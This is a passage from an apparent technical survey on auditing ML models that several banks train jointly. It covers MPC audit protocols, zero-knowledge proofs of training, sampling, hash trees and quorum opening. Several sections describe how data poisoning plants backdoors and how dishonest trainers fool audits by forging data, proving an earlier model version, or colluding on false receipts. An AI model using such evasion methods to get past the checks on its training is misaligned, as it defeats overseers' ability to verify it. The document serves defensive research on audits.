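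For a table of 27,000 records with 23 columns, committing and signing took 24 seconds. Checking the commitment inside MPC took about 2.2 hours with a technique for checking many values at once, and 4.5 days without it.

Cerebro audits one owner at a time, so it can't find problems that exist only across files, such as passages repeated from one file to another or small amounts of poisoned data in each of the three.

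Cerebro also differs from Arc in having the parties agree on an audit function when the audit begins. They can design it around whatever went wrong, but the bank under suspicion can object to it. Arc fixes the permitted functions in advance, which prevents anyone from vetoing an unwelcome one but also rules out any function the designers didn't foresee.

Cerebro also lets the parties set a *release policy*, a condition that the MPC run checks before it reveals the model, for example that the joint model is more accurate than each bank's own. A regulator's test could be one of these conditions, so Bank 1 couldn't collect the model and abandon the run before the regulator had an answer.

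*HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) runs the whole audit before training. Each bank uses zero-knowledge proofs to show the other banks certain statistics of its own file. When a test concerns the joint data, a small MPC run combines hidden statistics from the banks. The banks load their files before anyone reveals the tests, so none of them can adjust its data to pass. To confirm that a bank used the same file in the proofs and in MPC, the parties compute almost the same masked sum as in Arc. Arc adds a commitment short enough to store for a later audit.

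Chang and colleagues tested HOLMES with two parties, each holding 41,188 records from a bank's telemarketing campaign. The parties took only 29 seconds to check that all values were in range, compare the customers' ages with a target distribution, and test whether the data was balanced by age, job, marital status and education.

The last test took 22 of the 29 seconds. Those four attributes have 37,500 possible combinations, and secretly counting the records in each one would be very slow, so the parties randomly assign +1 or −1 to every combination and add up the signs of all the records. They do this with 200 different assignments, and the 200 totals are enough to estimate how far the real mix is from the desired one.

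Such tests suit a legal requirement that data be representative, but they are poor at catching an attacker. In simulated data, with each altered value off by one, the tests of the distribution didn't detect the errors until about 5% of the values were wrong. The tests of the mean detected them at about 10%, and the test of the variance at about 13%. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large dataset would pass easily. Chang and colleagues also leave the parties to decide which tests are necessary, and note that someone who repeats a test with different thresholds can work out a hidden average.

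### How a regulator could use Arc

In Arc, only someone who holds a receipt for a prediction can request an audit. Without this rule, anyone could extract information from the banks by asking about invented predictions. But the rule also prevents a supervisor who has never applied for a loan, and so has no receipt, from requesting an audit.

The simplest solution is for the supervisor to submit a test application, receive a decision and a receipt like any customer, and then request an audit. The audit function doesn't have to use the application, so it could just count the borrowers under 25 in the three files. This works with Arc as it stands if the banks put the count on the list of permitted functions. The supervisor can't get a receipt before the model is in service or after bank 1 has withdrawn it, though receipts issued before the withdrawal remain valid.

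The banks could also add the supervisor to the functionality and accept the training receipt as a basis for requests. That receipt already contains every commitment and signature needed to check the training files. Lycklama and colleagues didn't prove that this version is secure, though the change looks small. The banks would also need some other limit on the supervisor's requests. No system from 2025 or 2026 appears to have added a supervisor role like this.

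The supervisor also couldn't keep the question secret. In Arc, whoever requests an audit announces the function and its settings to all the parties, and hides only the application and the decision. The banks therefore learn what the supervisor suspects, although they can't change their files in response.

The fixed list of functions is a more serious limit, since the supervisor may need a search that nobody thought of before training. The banks could technically add a function later, because their commitments don't depend on what the parties compute, but they would have to agree to it, and the bank under suspicion could again refuse. It would be better to put broad templates on the list, such as a count of records with any combination of attributes, and let the supervisor fill in the attributes at audit time. Arc already accepts settings of this kind. But a broader template also lets the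 supervisor extract more through repeated questions.

### Files that no longer exist

Between training and audit, Arc stores only commitments, so every owner must keep its complete file. If bank 3 has deleted its file or refuses to enter it, the audit fails. The computing parties can tell the supervisor that bank 3 is responsible, but they can't answer any question about the combined data.

A guilty bank may prefer that outcome, because losing a file sounds better than poisoning a model and will probably bring a smaller penalty. Identifiable abort will deter banks only if the law or their contract punishes a missing file about as severely as the worst thing an audit could find.

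Cerebro treats any party that is offline during an audit as malicious, which would be hard on a bank with an innocent explanation. *A Survey On Secure Machine Learning* (2025) points out that it is difficult to hold a party conclusively to account if it claims to have lost its data. The bank may also have been legally obliged to delete its data.

If bank 3 erases even one borrower's record after training, at her request and in compliance with data protection law, its file no longer matches its commitment, and the computing parties name it as a cheater. The bank could avoid this by committing to each record separately, as a single trainer does in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024). It could then show that the remaining records are genuine, but the number of commitments would grow with the file.

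Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for cases where data owners are absent or have had to delete their data. During training, the computing parties save a compressed record of the gradients, and several model owners keep shares of it. The model owners can later trace a bad prediction to a data owner without asking anyone for the original files.

This solves the problem only for tracing, because nobody can use stored gradients to count borrowers under 25. It also weakens the deletion, because model owners who pooled their shares of the gradients might recover some of the data bank 3 had erased. A data protection authority could reasonably ask whether the bank had deleted the data at all.

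### If all three banks collude

Arc assumes that at least one of the computing parties in each MPC run is honest. That is reasonable while the banks distrust each other, but less so if they run the machines themselves and have the same thing to hide, such as all three having used records without permission. They could then train the model on those records, commit to three clean files, and sign a receipt that connects the clean files to the model, and every check in a later audit would pass.

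A supervisor could guard against this by requiring an independent organisation to run one of the machines during training. The other option is a proof of training, which would be convincing even if the banks controlled every machine.

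## Proving facts about hidden data with zero-knowledge proofs

A proof of training lets the auditor check the arithmetic of the training run without relying on signatures from the machines that took part. Most research on such proofs assumes one trainer who can see all the data. That problem is easier than the banks', but the proofs still take a lot of computation.

### ZkAudit's two parts

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* describes ZkAudit, which Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues built in 2024. Its first part ties the model to the data:

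1. The trainer commits to each record separately, sorts the commitments and publishes them.
2. A public source of random numbers fixes the order in which training goes through the records, so the trainer can't choose it.
3. The trainer starts from random weights or a public model. For each batch of records, it produces a proof that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed records.
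4. The trainer publishes these proofs and a commitment to the final weights.

In the second part, an auditor sends an audit function *F*. The trainer computes *F*(data, weights) and publishes the result, with a proof that it used the committed data and weights. Anyone can check the proof later without contacting the trainer. But the trainer must still have the data to answer an audit, and it can refuse, as it probably would if *F* returned the records themselves.

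Suppose a photographer suspects that a company trained a flower classifier on one of her pictures. She and the company agree on a neural network that turns any image into a list of numbers, called features, so that similar images get similar lists. The company runs this network on every training image and compares each list with the one for her picture. Without showing her the training images, it then publishes whether any list was similar enough to count as a match, and a proof that it made every comparison correctly. The proof covers all the commitments from step 1, so the company can't leave out an image that matches hers.

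The proof doesn't guarantee that the comparison was sensible. If the threshold for "similar" is too strict, a cropped copy of her picture may pass as a different image. If it is too loose, another photographer's picture of the same flower may count as a copy.

This audit cost $108 for a set of 1,020 flower images, or about 10 cents an image. An audit that worked out each item's demographic group and published summary statistics would cost the same. Loan records already state the borrower's age, so a bank could prove a count of borrowers under 25 without running a neural network.

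### What a proof of one training step contains

The hospitals' one-weight model shows what such a proof must cover. One training step on a patient with 12 days in hospital last year and 30 the year after moved the weight from 2 to 2.072. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the trainer multiplies everything except the 12 by 1,000 and fills in a grid:

| Quantity | Value | Rule that the proof checks |
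|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 24,000 | 2,000 × 12 |
| Error | −6,000 | 24,000 − 30,000 |
| Gradient | −72,000 | −6,000 × 12 |
| New weight | 2,072 | 2,000 − (−72,000 ÷ 1,000) |

The trainer commits to the grid and proves that each line obeys its rule, without revealing the numbers. A real network needs a far larger grid for a single image.

The division in the last line needs a trick, because the proof system can check only additions, multiplications and lookups in fixed tables. To divide *a* by *c*, the trainer supplies the answer *b* and a remainder *r*, and the proof checks that

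$$2a + c = 2c\,b + r, \qquad 0 \le r < 2c.$$

These conditions hold only if *b* is *a*/*c* rounded to the nearest whole number. For 7 ÷ 4, the trainer supplies *b* = 2 and *r* = 2, and both sides equal 18. An earlier system rounded down, but that is too coarse for training, which makes many small corrections. In tests by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, rounding down made image classifiers up to 11 percentage points less accurate.

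The proof system works modulo a large prime, so numbers that wrap around can satisfy a rule they should break. Modulo 101, for example, 2 × 54 = 108 = 7, so a proof that doesn't check for wraparound would accept 54 as half of 7. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) warn that a dishonest trainer could use such overflows to pass off a model that didn't come from the stated training. They found gaps in earlier proofs of training that let a trainer deviate, and added checks that keep every number within its proper range.

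ZKBoost is also the system closest to the banks' needs. It proves that XGBoost models were trained correctly. These models are common in finance and consist of many decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Because repeating the training inside a proof would be very slow, ZKBoost starts from the finished trees, sends every training record down each of them, and checks that each branching rule was the best one available. It can check many trees at once. ZKBoost requires a whole-number version of XGBoost, whose accuracy was within 1% of the ordinary version's in tests on credit-default data and other datasets.

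### What proofs of training cost

In 2024, ZkAudit took between 47.5 seconds and five and a half minutes to prove one training step on one image, depending on how much precision the trainer kept. The model was a full-size MobileNet, a compact image classifier. Checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds. Proving a complete fine-tuning run cost as little as $282 in cloud computing, with the model's accuracy within 1% of ordinary training.

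The audits cost extra. Checking whether a film recommender had suppressed a particular film cost about $10. Auditing how the recommender would have behaved with different inputs or settings cost $8,456 because the trainer had to prove two training runs.

The first practical proofs of training were even more limited. In 2023, Garg, Goel and colleagues proved the training of logistic regression, a simple statistical model. In 2024, Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues extended such proofs to deep networks with a system called Kaizen. Kaizen took about 15 minutes to prove one training iteration of VGG-11, an image classifier with 10 million parameters, and training takes many thousands of iterations. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026), Tan, Gascón and colleagues estimate that proving 150 passes through the data for this network would take 118,671 hours,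 or more than 13 years.

Fine-tuning a small adapter takes much less computation to prove. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports proof times of 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step on texts of up to 2,048 tokens. The trainer's commitment to each record includes its source, its licence and a fingerprint of the code that prepared it. A public manifest lists the acceptable licences and sets a quota for each kind of text. Each step's proof shows that the batch came from the committed records and followed the manifest.

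The quotas are linear rules. Let *eₜ* mark the records that step *t* used, let *M* sort the records into categories, and let γ hold the limit for each category. The trainer proves that, over one pass through the data,

$$\sum_t M e_t \le \gamma.$$

If the limit for medical texts is 1,000 and training has already used 990, a batch with 20 more would break the rule. Checking running totals this way could help with legal limits on sources or requirements for a balanced dataset. One pass over the researchers' 200,000 examples takes 3,125 steps, so proving them one after another would take 15 to 27 hours. A trainer with several machines can prove steps in parallel.

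*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed training from the proof altogether. The table compares the systems, using Liang and colleagues' figures for the first two. It leaves out the time to commit to the data or weights, which was about an hour for Garg and colleagues' system.

| System | What one proof covers | Size | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues | training a logistic regression | 1,000 parameters | 10 min | 30 s |
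| Kaizen | one training iteration | 10.1 million | 15 min | 0.13 s |
| ZkAudit | one training step on one image | 3.5 million | up to 5.5 min | 0.01 s |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | one step of adapter training | adapter of width 8 or 16 | 17–31 s | under 0.2 s for the final proof |
| zkLLMPoT | one evaluation on 512 tokens | 1.1 to 1.5 billion | 41–59 s | under 0.5 s |

### Proving something easier than training

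zkLLMPoT proves only how a finished model performs on the auditor's text, although its full title includes the phrase "proof of training". The auditor first chooses a measure, such as how well the model predicts the next word, and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer then commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the text, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit it. Finally, the trainer runs the model once on the text and proves the score.

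Proving one evaluation takes the same time whether the model trained for a day or a year. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof takes 131 seconds. Their figures are sums of the times for the main operations, measured on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof on real text may take longer. Committing to the weights takes about two to three and a half minutes for the models in the table, but the trainer does that only once.

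The proof achieves this speed by not covering the training data. An auditor can submit a particular passage and check whether the model predicts it unusually well, which is a common sign that the passage was in the training data. But a model can also predict a passage well because the passage is full of stock phrases. The auditor cannot use this test to learn a fact such as the number of borrowers under 25.

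With zkLLMPoT, as with any test of the model's behaviour, nobody learns anything beyond the final model. An auditor can use it to test behaviour without receiving the weights, but needs a different proof to establish facts about the training records.

As a compromise, Tan and colleagues' proof uses the committed training data without replaying the training. It repeatedly nudges the model's weights in directions that make it do worse on small batches of that data, and measures how steadily the model responds. Models that have learned general patterns tend to respond steadily, while overfitted or backdoored models tend to respond erratically. In the researchers' experiments, this measure, called directional sharpness, flagged such models even when their test accuracy looked normal.

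For VGG-11, the proof took 89 minutes instead of an estimated 13 years. The method is attractive against poisoning because an auditor doesn't need to know a backdoor's trigger. But Tan and colleagues warn that no measure of this kind can be expected to catch every backdoor. They also assume that the committed data is authentic, but a bank could poison its own file before committing to it.

### When nobody holds all the data

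Cryptographers call the hidden information behind a proof its *witness*. In ZkAudit, the trainer holds the whole witness. For the banks' model, the witness consists of three loan files and every intermediate value of the training run, and no single party has seen all of it.

Each bank can still prove facts about its own committed file, for example that it contains no borrower under 18. HOLMES already uses proofs of this kind. If all three banks prove this, the auditor knows that the combined data contains no borrower under 18 either. But the auditor can't use these separate proofs to find a borrower who appears in two files, or to confirm that the model was trained on all three.

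Federated learning partly avoids the problem. Each participant sees its own records and the updates it computes from them, so it can prove its own training steps. Akgül and colleagues simulated this with 50 and 200 participants. In their simulations, a coordinator checks the proofs for a random share of the steps. The banks could do the same, but they would have to send their updates to a coordinator, which they chose MPC to avoid.

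*Collaborative proofs* keep the witness hidden from everyone. Ozdemir and Boneh introduced them in 2022 for succinct proofs, and *Collaborative CP-NIZKs* (2024) gives a more general definition. Producing a proof is a computation, so several parties can run it under MPC. Each bank enters its shares of the files, the model and the intermediate values. The output is one proof, which the auditor checks as if a single prover had made it.

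The banks' privacy requires that no more than an agreed number of them collude. But the auditor doesn't have to assume that any bank is honest, because even all three together can't produce a valid proof of a false statement. This protects the auditor when all the banks conspire, which is the case where Arc fails.

A bank can still sabotage the proof by deviating from the protocol. With the standard construction, the honest banks can't necessarily identify who was responsible, so they would need to add identifiable abort, as in Arc.

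In Ozdemir and Boneh's experiments over a fast network, a collaborative proof that was secure against a malicious minority of provers took about as long as a proof from a single prover. Protection against all but one of the provers roughly doubled the time. The added time is small because much of the work consists of multiplying hidden numbers by public values and adding up the results, which each party can do on its own shares without sending messages.

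But an ordinary proof of training is already very slow, so a collaborative proof of VGG-11's training would still take at least 13 years by Tan and colleagues' estimate. The banks would also have to train the model under MPC and either store their shares of every intermediate value or recompute them.

In rare cases, VeilTune makes an error when it trims surplus digits, and an honest run with such an error would fail a proof that requires exact arithmetic. The banks would need either a slower trimming method or a proof whose rules describe these errors and how the protocol handles them.

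No system published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have proved the training of a language model that several parties trained under MPC. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists as an open question which statements about distributed training are worth proving and feasible to prove. Liang and colleagues leave jointly held models to future work.

A more modest combination looks feasible sooner. The banks could use Arc's receipts to link their files to the model, and a collaborative proof only for the audit function. The proof would then cover one count or search instead of millions of training operations. The supervisor could check the answer without trusting the machines that computed it, but could be sure that the files were the right ones only if at least one computing party was honest during training.

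### Valid proofs over forged data

A proof of training, like the commitment it relies on, doesn't show that the records describe real people or real loans. If bank 3 commits to invented borrowers or changes the labels on real ones, correct training on that file still produces a valid proof. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues name two major limitations of ZkAudit. It doesn't protect against poisoned data, and it reveals the model's architecture, though not its weights.

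Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, show how a trainer can exploit this. In one example, an insurer saves money by denying claims, and an auditor requires a zero-knowledge proof that the insurer's model decides test cases accurately. If the insurer knows the test cases before it commits to its training data, it can design the data so that a model honestly trained on it handles those cases well and others badly. Every proof is valid because the insurer did train on the committed data.

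In one experiment, the model passed an audit that required 99% accuracy but then scored only about 30% on new cases of the same kind. Similar attacks worked against proofs of fairness and proofs of differentially private training, and for the latter the attacker didn't need to know any test cases. Common statistical tests that compare the training data with the test data didn't reveal the forgery.

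Luck and colleagues examined nine published auditing schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. The papers on three of the six don't describe the procedure fully enough for a firm verdict, but they suggest using public datasets, which would make the schemes vulnerable. The researchers stress that the schemes' cryptography is sound. But it proves only that a model performed well on one particular dataset, and an auditor wants to know how the model will perform after deployment.

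Their remedy is to test the model on data that is independent of both the model and its training data. In practice, the trainer commits first and the auditor then draws fresh cases, as in zkLLMPoT. If the trainer learns the cases used in one audit, the auditor needs fresh ones for the next. Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit has the audited property, up to a small error, however the trainer produced it.

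This works for accuracy and fairness on ordinary cases, but it wouldn't expose a backdoor, because new loan applications from ordinary customers won't contain the trigger. An auditor also can't use it to check whether the training data was lawful or representative.

The term "data forging" has another meaning that is more worrying for an auditor who needs facts about the data. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) uses it for attacks that produce apparent evidence that a model was trained on one dataset when it was trained on another. This is possible in principle with the hospitals' one-weight model, where training on either of two patients' records gives the same weight, 2.072. A hospital could train on one patient's record, commit to the other's and give a valid proof of training, because training on the committed record produces the same model.

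A substitute dataset that exactly reproduces the training updates is much harder to find when the model has millions of weights. A proof of training that requires exact arithmetic would reject a dataset that reproduces them only approximately. ZkAudit makes forgery even harder because the trainer must commit to its records before learning the order in which training will use them.

### Stages that the proof leaves out

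A trainer can also truthfully prove one stage of training without disclosing others. Suppose a company proves that it fine-tuned a model on clean data, then trains it further on other data and deploys the later version. The proof is still valid, but only for the earlier version, which nobody uses.

An auditor can prevent this by requiring each prediction to come with a proof that it was made using the committed weights. For large language models, such proofs are still too slow for routine use. Allen and colleagues describe the current tools as early-stage infrastructure, not a replacement for ordinary high-volume services. A less demanding option is to request proofs for a few randomly chosen predictions, which would catch a company that had switched models entirely.

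A proof can also leave out the beginning of training. Verifiable Fine-Tuning starts from a public model and proves only what happened after that. If the banks fine-tune a downloaded language model, their proof can't show what text its developer trained it on, or whether someone had already planted a backdoor in it. A regulator who wants to check that no dangerous material was used in training would also need a proof for the original model, and a language model's pretraining run is far too large for any current method to prove.

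Another gap is data preparation, since a company might remove inconvenient records from a table before committing to it. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues note that a complete audit must combine ZkAudit with evidence that the input data is valid and that the trainer processed it correctly. Proof systems for general computer programs could prove that the processing was correct if the trainer also committed to the original data.

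### Tying the committed data to the world

Many sources don't sign their records, so a protocol can't always check signatures. Allen and colleagues suggest an alternative for data that a person can view on a website. With an *oracle*, a patient can log in to her hospital's website, forward her record and prove that it came from that site unaltered. The hospital doesn't have to change its systems. She can also forward only part of the record, and the oracle can send the data encrypted to protected hardware.

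An oracle proves where data came from, but not that it is correct. If the hospital's website has the wrong diagnosis, the forwarded record will too. The method helps least with the three banks, because each bank is the source of its own loan records. A bank that invents borrowers can also sign their records or display them on its own website.

The supervisor would therefore need evidence from outside the bank. It could ask each bank to prove that the number and total value of the loans in its committed file match the figures in its audited accounts. A bank that had added a few hundred invented loans would then have to remove real ones or falsify its accounts as well. The supervisor could also contact the borrowers in a sample of records, but the bank would have to disclose who they are.

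Melissaris and colleagues propose combining a proof of training with proofs that the data meets agreed conditions, such as coming from approved sources or excluding certain copyrighted works. Proofs about the data are only as reliable as the information they use. In Verifiable Fine-Tuning, for example, the commitment prevents a trainer from changing a record's licence label later, but the trainer could have entered a false label before committing to the data.

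Some legal standards can't be translated into a condition that a proof can check. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) treats zero-knowledge proofs as evidence about precisely defined computations. Auditors weigh this evidence when they decide whether a system complies with the law. For example, a bank can prove that 8% of the borrowers in its file are under 25, but the supervisor must judge whether that makes the data "sufficiently representative" under the AI Act.

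## Opening part of the data to an auditor

A supervisor can't learn from a count or a proof that bank 2 labelled its loans carelessly, or that a conversation in bank 3's file looks like an attempt to plant a backdoor. Somebody has to read the records to find problems like these. With *selective disclosure*, the supervisor reads some of the records while the rest stay hidden. The designs differ mainly in how the disclosed records are chosen.

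### Each bank shows its own file

The simplest way is for Bank 2 to give the supervisor its file, which the supervisor checks against the commitment on the training receipt. This needs no further MPC run, and Banks 1 and 3 receive nothing. Bank 2 decides whether to do this, unless a law requires or forbids it. The supervisor can then investigate any question about the file, including questions nobody foresaw before training, but it can't find problems that exist only across several files. A supervisor that copies all three files can look for those too, but it then holds the pooled dataset that the banks used MPC to avoid creating.

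A matching commitment proves little if all three banks conspired, because they could have trained on other files and signed a false receipt. An auditor who is allowed to read the data can test for this by repeating part of the training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed such a test for a company that trains a model alone. The company gives the auditor a *training transcript*, which consists of the data, the code and copies of the weights saved at intervals (checkpoints). The auditor must keep all of this secret. There are three main checks:

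1. The company hashes every record and uses the result to set the random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one record changes the whole order, so the company can't easily invent another dataset that leads to the same model.
2. Models briefly fit the text they have just trained on better than other text. The auditor tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the data that the company says it had just used.
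3. The auditor repeats the training between two checkpoints and compares the resulting weights, allowing for small differences between machines.

With a 1% sample of the data, the first two checks took 1.3% as much computing as the training. In experiments on a model with 124 million parameters, the second check detected invented checkpoints and missing data. It couldn't detect extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which text to test for. Repeating the training detected even a 5% addition to one segment, but an auditor can realistically repeat only a few segments. Choi and colleagues warn that small additions in a few places would go undetected, so the method can't yet find backdoors or copyright violations.

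*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) addresses this weakness. During training, a program records a hash of the data and a short fingerprint of the weights for every update, and repeats about 1% of the updates, chosen at random. This slowed training of a 2-billion-parameter model by at most 19%, and in the paper's tests it caught added data that the earlier method missed.

The check works better when the additions are spread over more updates. If a company puts 250 undeclared documents into 250 different updates, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is 0.99²⁵⁰, or about 8%. If it puts them into ten updates, the chance is 90%. Liu and Sharma spread the additions evenly in their tests, which makes detection easier. They also assume that the company can't tamper with the recording program, although it runs on the company's own machines.

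Two other papers address the practical obstacles. *OVIG* (2026) compares gradients while allowing for the differences that arise between types of hardware even in an honest run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes sending the transcript to a data centre that both sides trust, which would repeat parts of the run.

All these methods assume that one trainer has the whole transcript. In an MPC run the checkpoints exist only as shares, but the computing parties could keep those shares. For VeilTune's small adapter, one checkpoint would take only about 1 MB per party. After training, the supervisor would choose a segment. The parties would then open the checkpoints at its start and end to the supervisor, and the banks would open the records used in between. The supervisor would also need to know which steps VeilTune had secretly cancelled. It could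 then verify that segment even if every bank was dishonest, with far less computation than a proof of training requires. No published system appears to do this yet.

None of these methods detects a poisoned record that a bank declares as part of its data. The supervisor can find such a record only by reading it.

### A random sample

Choi and colleagues suggest arranging the hashes in a tree so that the trainer can reveal just part of the data. If bank 2 has four records, it hashes each one together with a different random string. It then hashes the first two results together and the last two together, hashes those two values into a single root, and publishes the root.

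To open record 3, the bank sends the supervisor the record, its random string, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The supervisor recomputes the root and compares it with the published one. The other records stay hidden. With a billion records, each opening needs about 30 hashes, or less than 1 KB.

The bank must publish the root before anyone draws the sample, or it could put harmless records in the chosen positions. After the draw, the bank can't choose which records to open, and the supervisor should count any record the bank can't or won't open as a bad one. The records go straight to the supervisor, so the other banks learn nothing about them.

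If the supervisor draws the positions alone, outsiders must trust it not to favour a bank. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) replaces the supervisor's draw with a public *randomness beacon*, a network of organisations that jointly publishes an unpredictable number every three seconds. The data owner registers its commitment with several independent servers, and a number the beacon publishes a few seconds later determines the sample. Anyone with the servers' signed receipts can check that the owner opened the right records.

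A dishonest owner could still prepare several commitments to the same data and show only the one whose sample contains the fewest bad records. Suppose 10 of the owner's 1,000 records are bad and the sample contains 100. Karamuk and colleagues calculate that the owner has a 35% chance of escaping detection with one attempt and an 88% chance with five. In their design, the servers therefore accept only one commitment under a name agreed in advance, and the auditor later asks them which commitment the owner registered. This works if at least one of the required servers is honest.

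Joint training makes both problems easier to solve. The training receipt lists a single commitment for each bank, so a bank can't swap it for a more favorable one after the draw. Karamuk and colleagues also note that a sample can't show whether the owner left data out of its commitment. In a system like Arc, data that a bank leaves out can't enter the training run as long as at least one computing party is honest.

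The banks may not need a hash tree, because Arc's computing parties already check each file against its commitment at the start of a joint audit. The parties could then use public randomness to choose records and send the supervisor their shares of those records, which would add almost no time.

### How large the sample must be

If a share *p* of the records is bad, a random sample of *n* records contains at least one of them with probability

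$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

For a 95% chance, *n* must be about 3/*p*. The table applies this to the 250 poisoned documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, and to a source with 5% bad records.

| Bad records | Total records | Chance that a sample of 4,000 contains one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1 billion | 0.1% | 12 million |
| 250 | 1 million | 63% | 12,000 |
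| 250 | 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1,200 |
| 5% | any large number | practically 100% | 59 |

The manual sample of 4,000 records in China's standard is therefore ample for its purpose. If 5% of a source is bad, the sample will contain about 200 bad records, and the supervisor can estimate the true share to within about 0.7 percentage points.

For a pretraining dataset with 250 poisoned documents, the same sample is nearly useless. To have a good chance of finding one, the supervisor must open about 1.2% of the data, however large the dataset is. For a billion documents, that is 12 million, which would take one person about 17 working years to read at ten seconds each. Software could read them much faster, but the owners would still have to disclose them. Fine-tuning data is much easier to audit this way. If the banks train a chatbot on 100,000 conversations, the same 1.2% is only 1,200. These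 figures assume that the reader recognises a poisoned record on seeing it, which isn't always possible.

The supervisor can improve its chances by sampling more heavily where a problem seems likely. Suppose software ranks the billion documents by how suspicious they look, and 200 of the 250 poisoned ones fall in the top 1%. A sample of 4,000 documents from that group has about an 8% chance of finding at least one, and a sample of 150,000 has a 95% chance. If the attacker has made the poisoned documents look ordinary, the top 1% may contain none of them, and sampling there would find nothing.

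Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, measured this trade-off for a company that fine-tunes a model on a client's behalf. The company commits to a record of every training step. The auditor then draws steps at random, favouring those with unusual reported figures, and repeats them using the opened data and checkpoints. The group of unusual steps contained 9 of 15 steps in which the researchers had changed the learning rate, but only 1 of 15 in which they had skipped the update. With sample sizes chosen to give a 90% chance of drawing a bad step, favouring unusual steps cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with changed learning rates. When the group contained none of the bad steps, the audit took 38% longer than with plain random sampling. Xia and colleagues chose the sample sizes using their knowledge of where the bad steps were, which a real auditor wouldn't have.

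### Opening only what matches a list

If a supervisor already knows what it is looking for, such as stolen documents or passages an attacker used elsewhere, it can compare a list of these with the banks' files and open only the records that match. The list may also have to stay secret, because an attacker who saw it could avoid using anything on it.

Cryptographers have a simple way to make such a comparison. Suppose bank 2 hashes a record to the number 2, and an identical item on the supervisor's list also gives 2. The bank raises its number to a secret power, 3, and sends the result, 8. The supervisor raises its own number to a secret power, 7, and sends 128, which is 27 modulo 101. Each then applies its power to the number it received:

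$$8^7 \equiv 27^3 \equiv 89 \pmod{101}.$$

The results agree, so the record matches. A record with the hash 5 would end up as 16. With numbers of a realistic size, neither side can recover the other's entries. The bank then reveals the matching record to the supervisor, who can check it against the bank's hash tree.

This version assumes that bank 2 enters its real file. To enforce that, the parties can run the comparison as a joint computation that first checks every file against its commitment. Only the supervisor receives the matching records, so the banks don't learn the list or one another's matches.

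Matching finds a known item even if it is the only one in a billion records, where a random sample would almost certainly miss it. But it can't find items the auditor doesn't already know about, and an exact comparison fails if the attacker changes a single character. Comparing features, as in the flower-picture audit, catches some altered copies, but Karamuk and colleagues point out that people can rephrase text to evade checks for shared word sequences. Looser comparisons also cause innocent records to be opened. At one false match per million records, a search through a billion would open 1,000 of them.

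Whoever writes the list decides which records the banks open. A supervisor could add the details of a journalist or a political opponent and find out whether any bank has that person's records. The banks can't object to entries they can't see, so a second body should approve the list and commit to it before the search. The joint computation could also limit the number of records it opens.

Sampling and matching can both miss a few hundred poisoned documents hidden among a billion. A sample is unlikely to include any of them, and if nobody has seen them before, they won't be on a list to match against.

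### Opening by quorum

So far the supervisor depends on each bank to keep its file and cooperate. *Catching MPC Cheaters* (Cunningham, Fuller and Yakoubov, 2016) offers a way to avoid this through a property called *openability*, which allows a "distinguished coalition" to recover everyone's inputs. Fuller explains on his website that this is for extreme cases, in which a real-world event shows that someone lied about their input. For example, a joint audit might report that none of the banks' borrowers is under 18, and then a 16-year-old might sue over her loan.

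The method uses *verifiable encryption*, in which each bank encrypts its input with the coalition's key and gives a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted copy contains what it entered. The coalition can open this copy after the run, even if the bank has deleted its own file. But this makes lawful deletion harder, because a bank that erases a borrower's record can't erase the encrypted copy.

The protocol also identifies everyone who cheats during the computation, even if the cheaters outnumber the honest parties. If nobody cheats, the main phase involves as much computation and communication as the protocol it builds on. The preparatory phase takes more work, because the parties must create a commitment for every share. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications* (2025) avoids the slow calculations that those commitments require, and lets a computation continue after someone cheats.

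The banks would have to decide who belongs to the coalition. Suppose they choose a court, the supervisor and one representative of the banks, and want any two of them to be able to open the data. If the key is 12, they pick a random number, say 5, and calculate 12 + 5*x* modulo 101 for *x* = 1, 2 and 3. The court gets 17, the supervisor 22 and the representative 27. Any two of them can work out the line through their points, and its value at *x* = 0 is the key. One member alone learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a line through that member's point. In practice, the banks would create the key inside MPC so that nobody ever sees it whole.

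Requiring all three to agree would be safer, but the banks' representative could then block every opening. If each member independently has a 5% chance of losing its share to a thief, the thief's chance of getting the key is about 0.01% when all three shares are needed and 0.7% when two are enough. But if each member also has a 5% chance of refusing to help or losing its share, the chance that the supervisor can't open the data is 14% when all three are needed and 0.7% when two are enough. The two-member rule is probably better for an audit that a guilty bank wants to prevent.

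If one key encrypted everything, the coalition could open all three files when it needed only one record. The banks can limit this by using a separate key for each bank or each record. The coalition's members can also decrypt a record together without reassembling the key, and send the result only to the supervisor.

### Tracing first, then opening

An audit can also start from a bad decision. In a joint audit like Arc's, the computing parties score every record by its influence on that decision, using a method such as UTrace. They then open only the highest-scoring records, perhaps 20, to the supervisor. They keep the scores hidden, because a full list of scores can reveal which borrowers defaulted.

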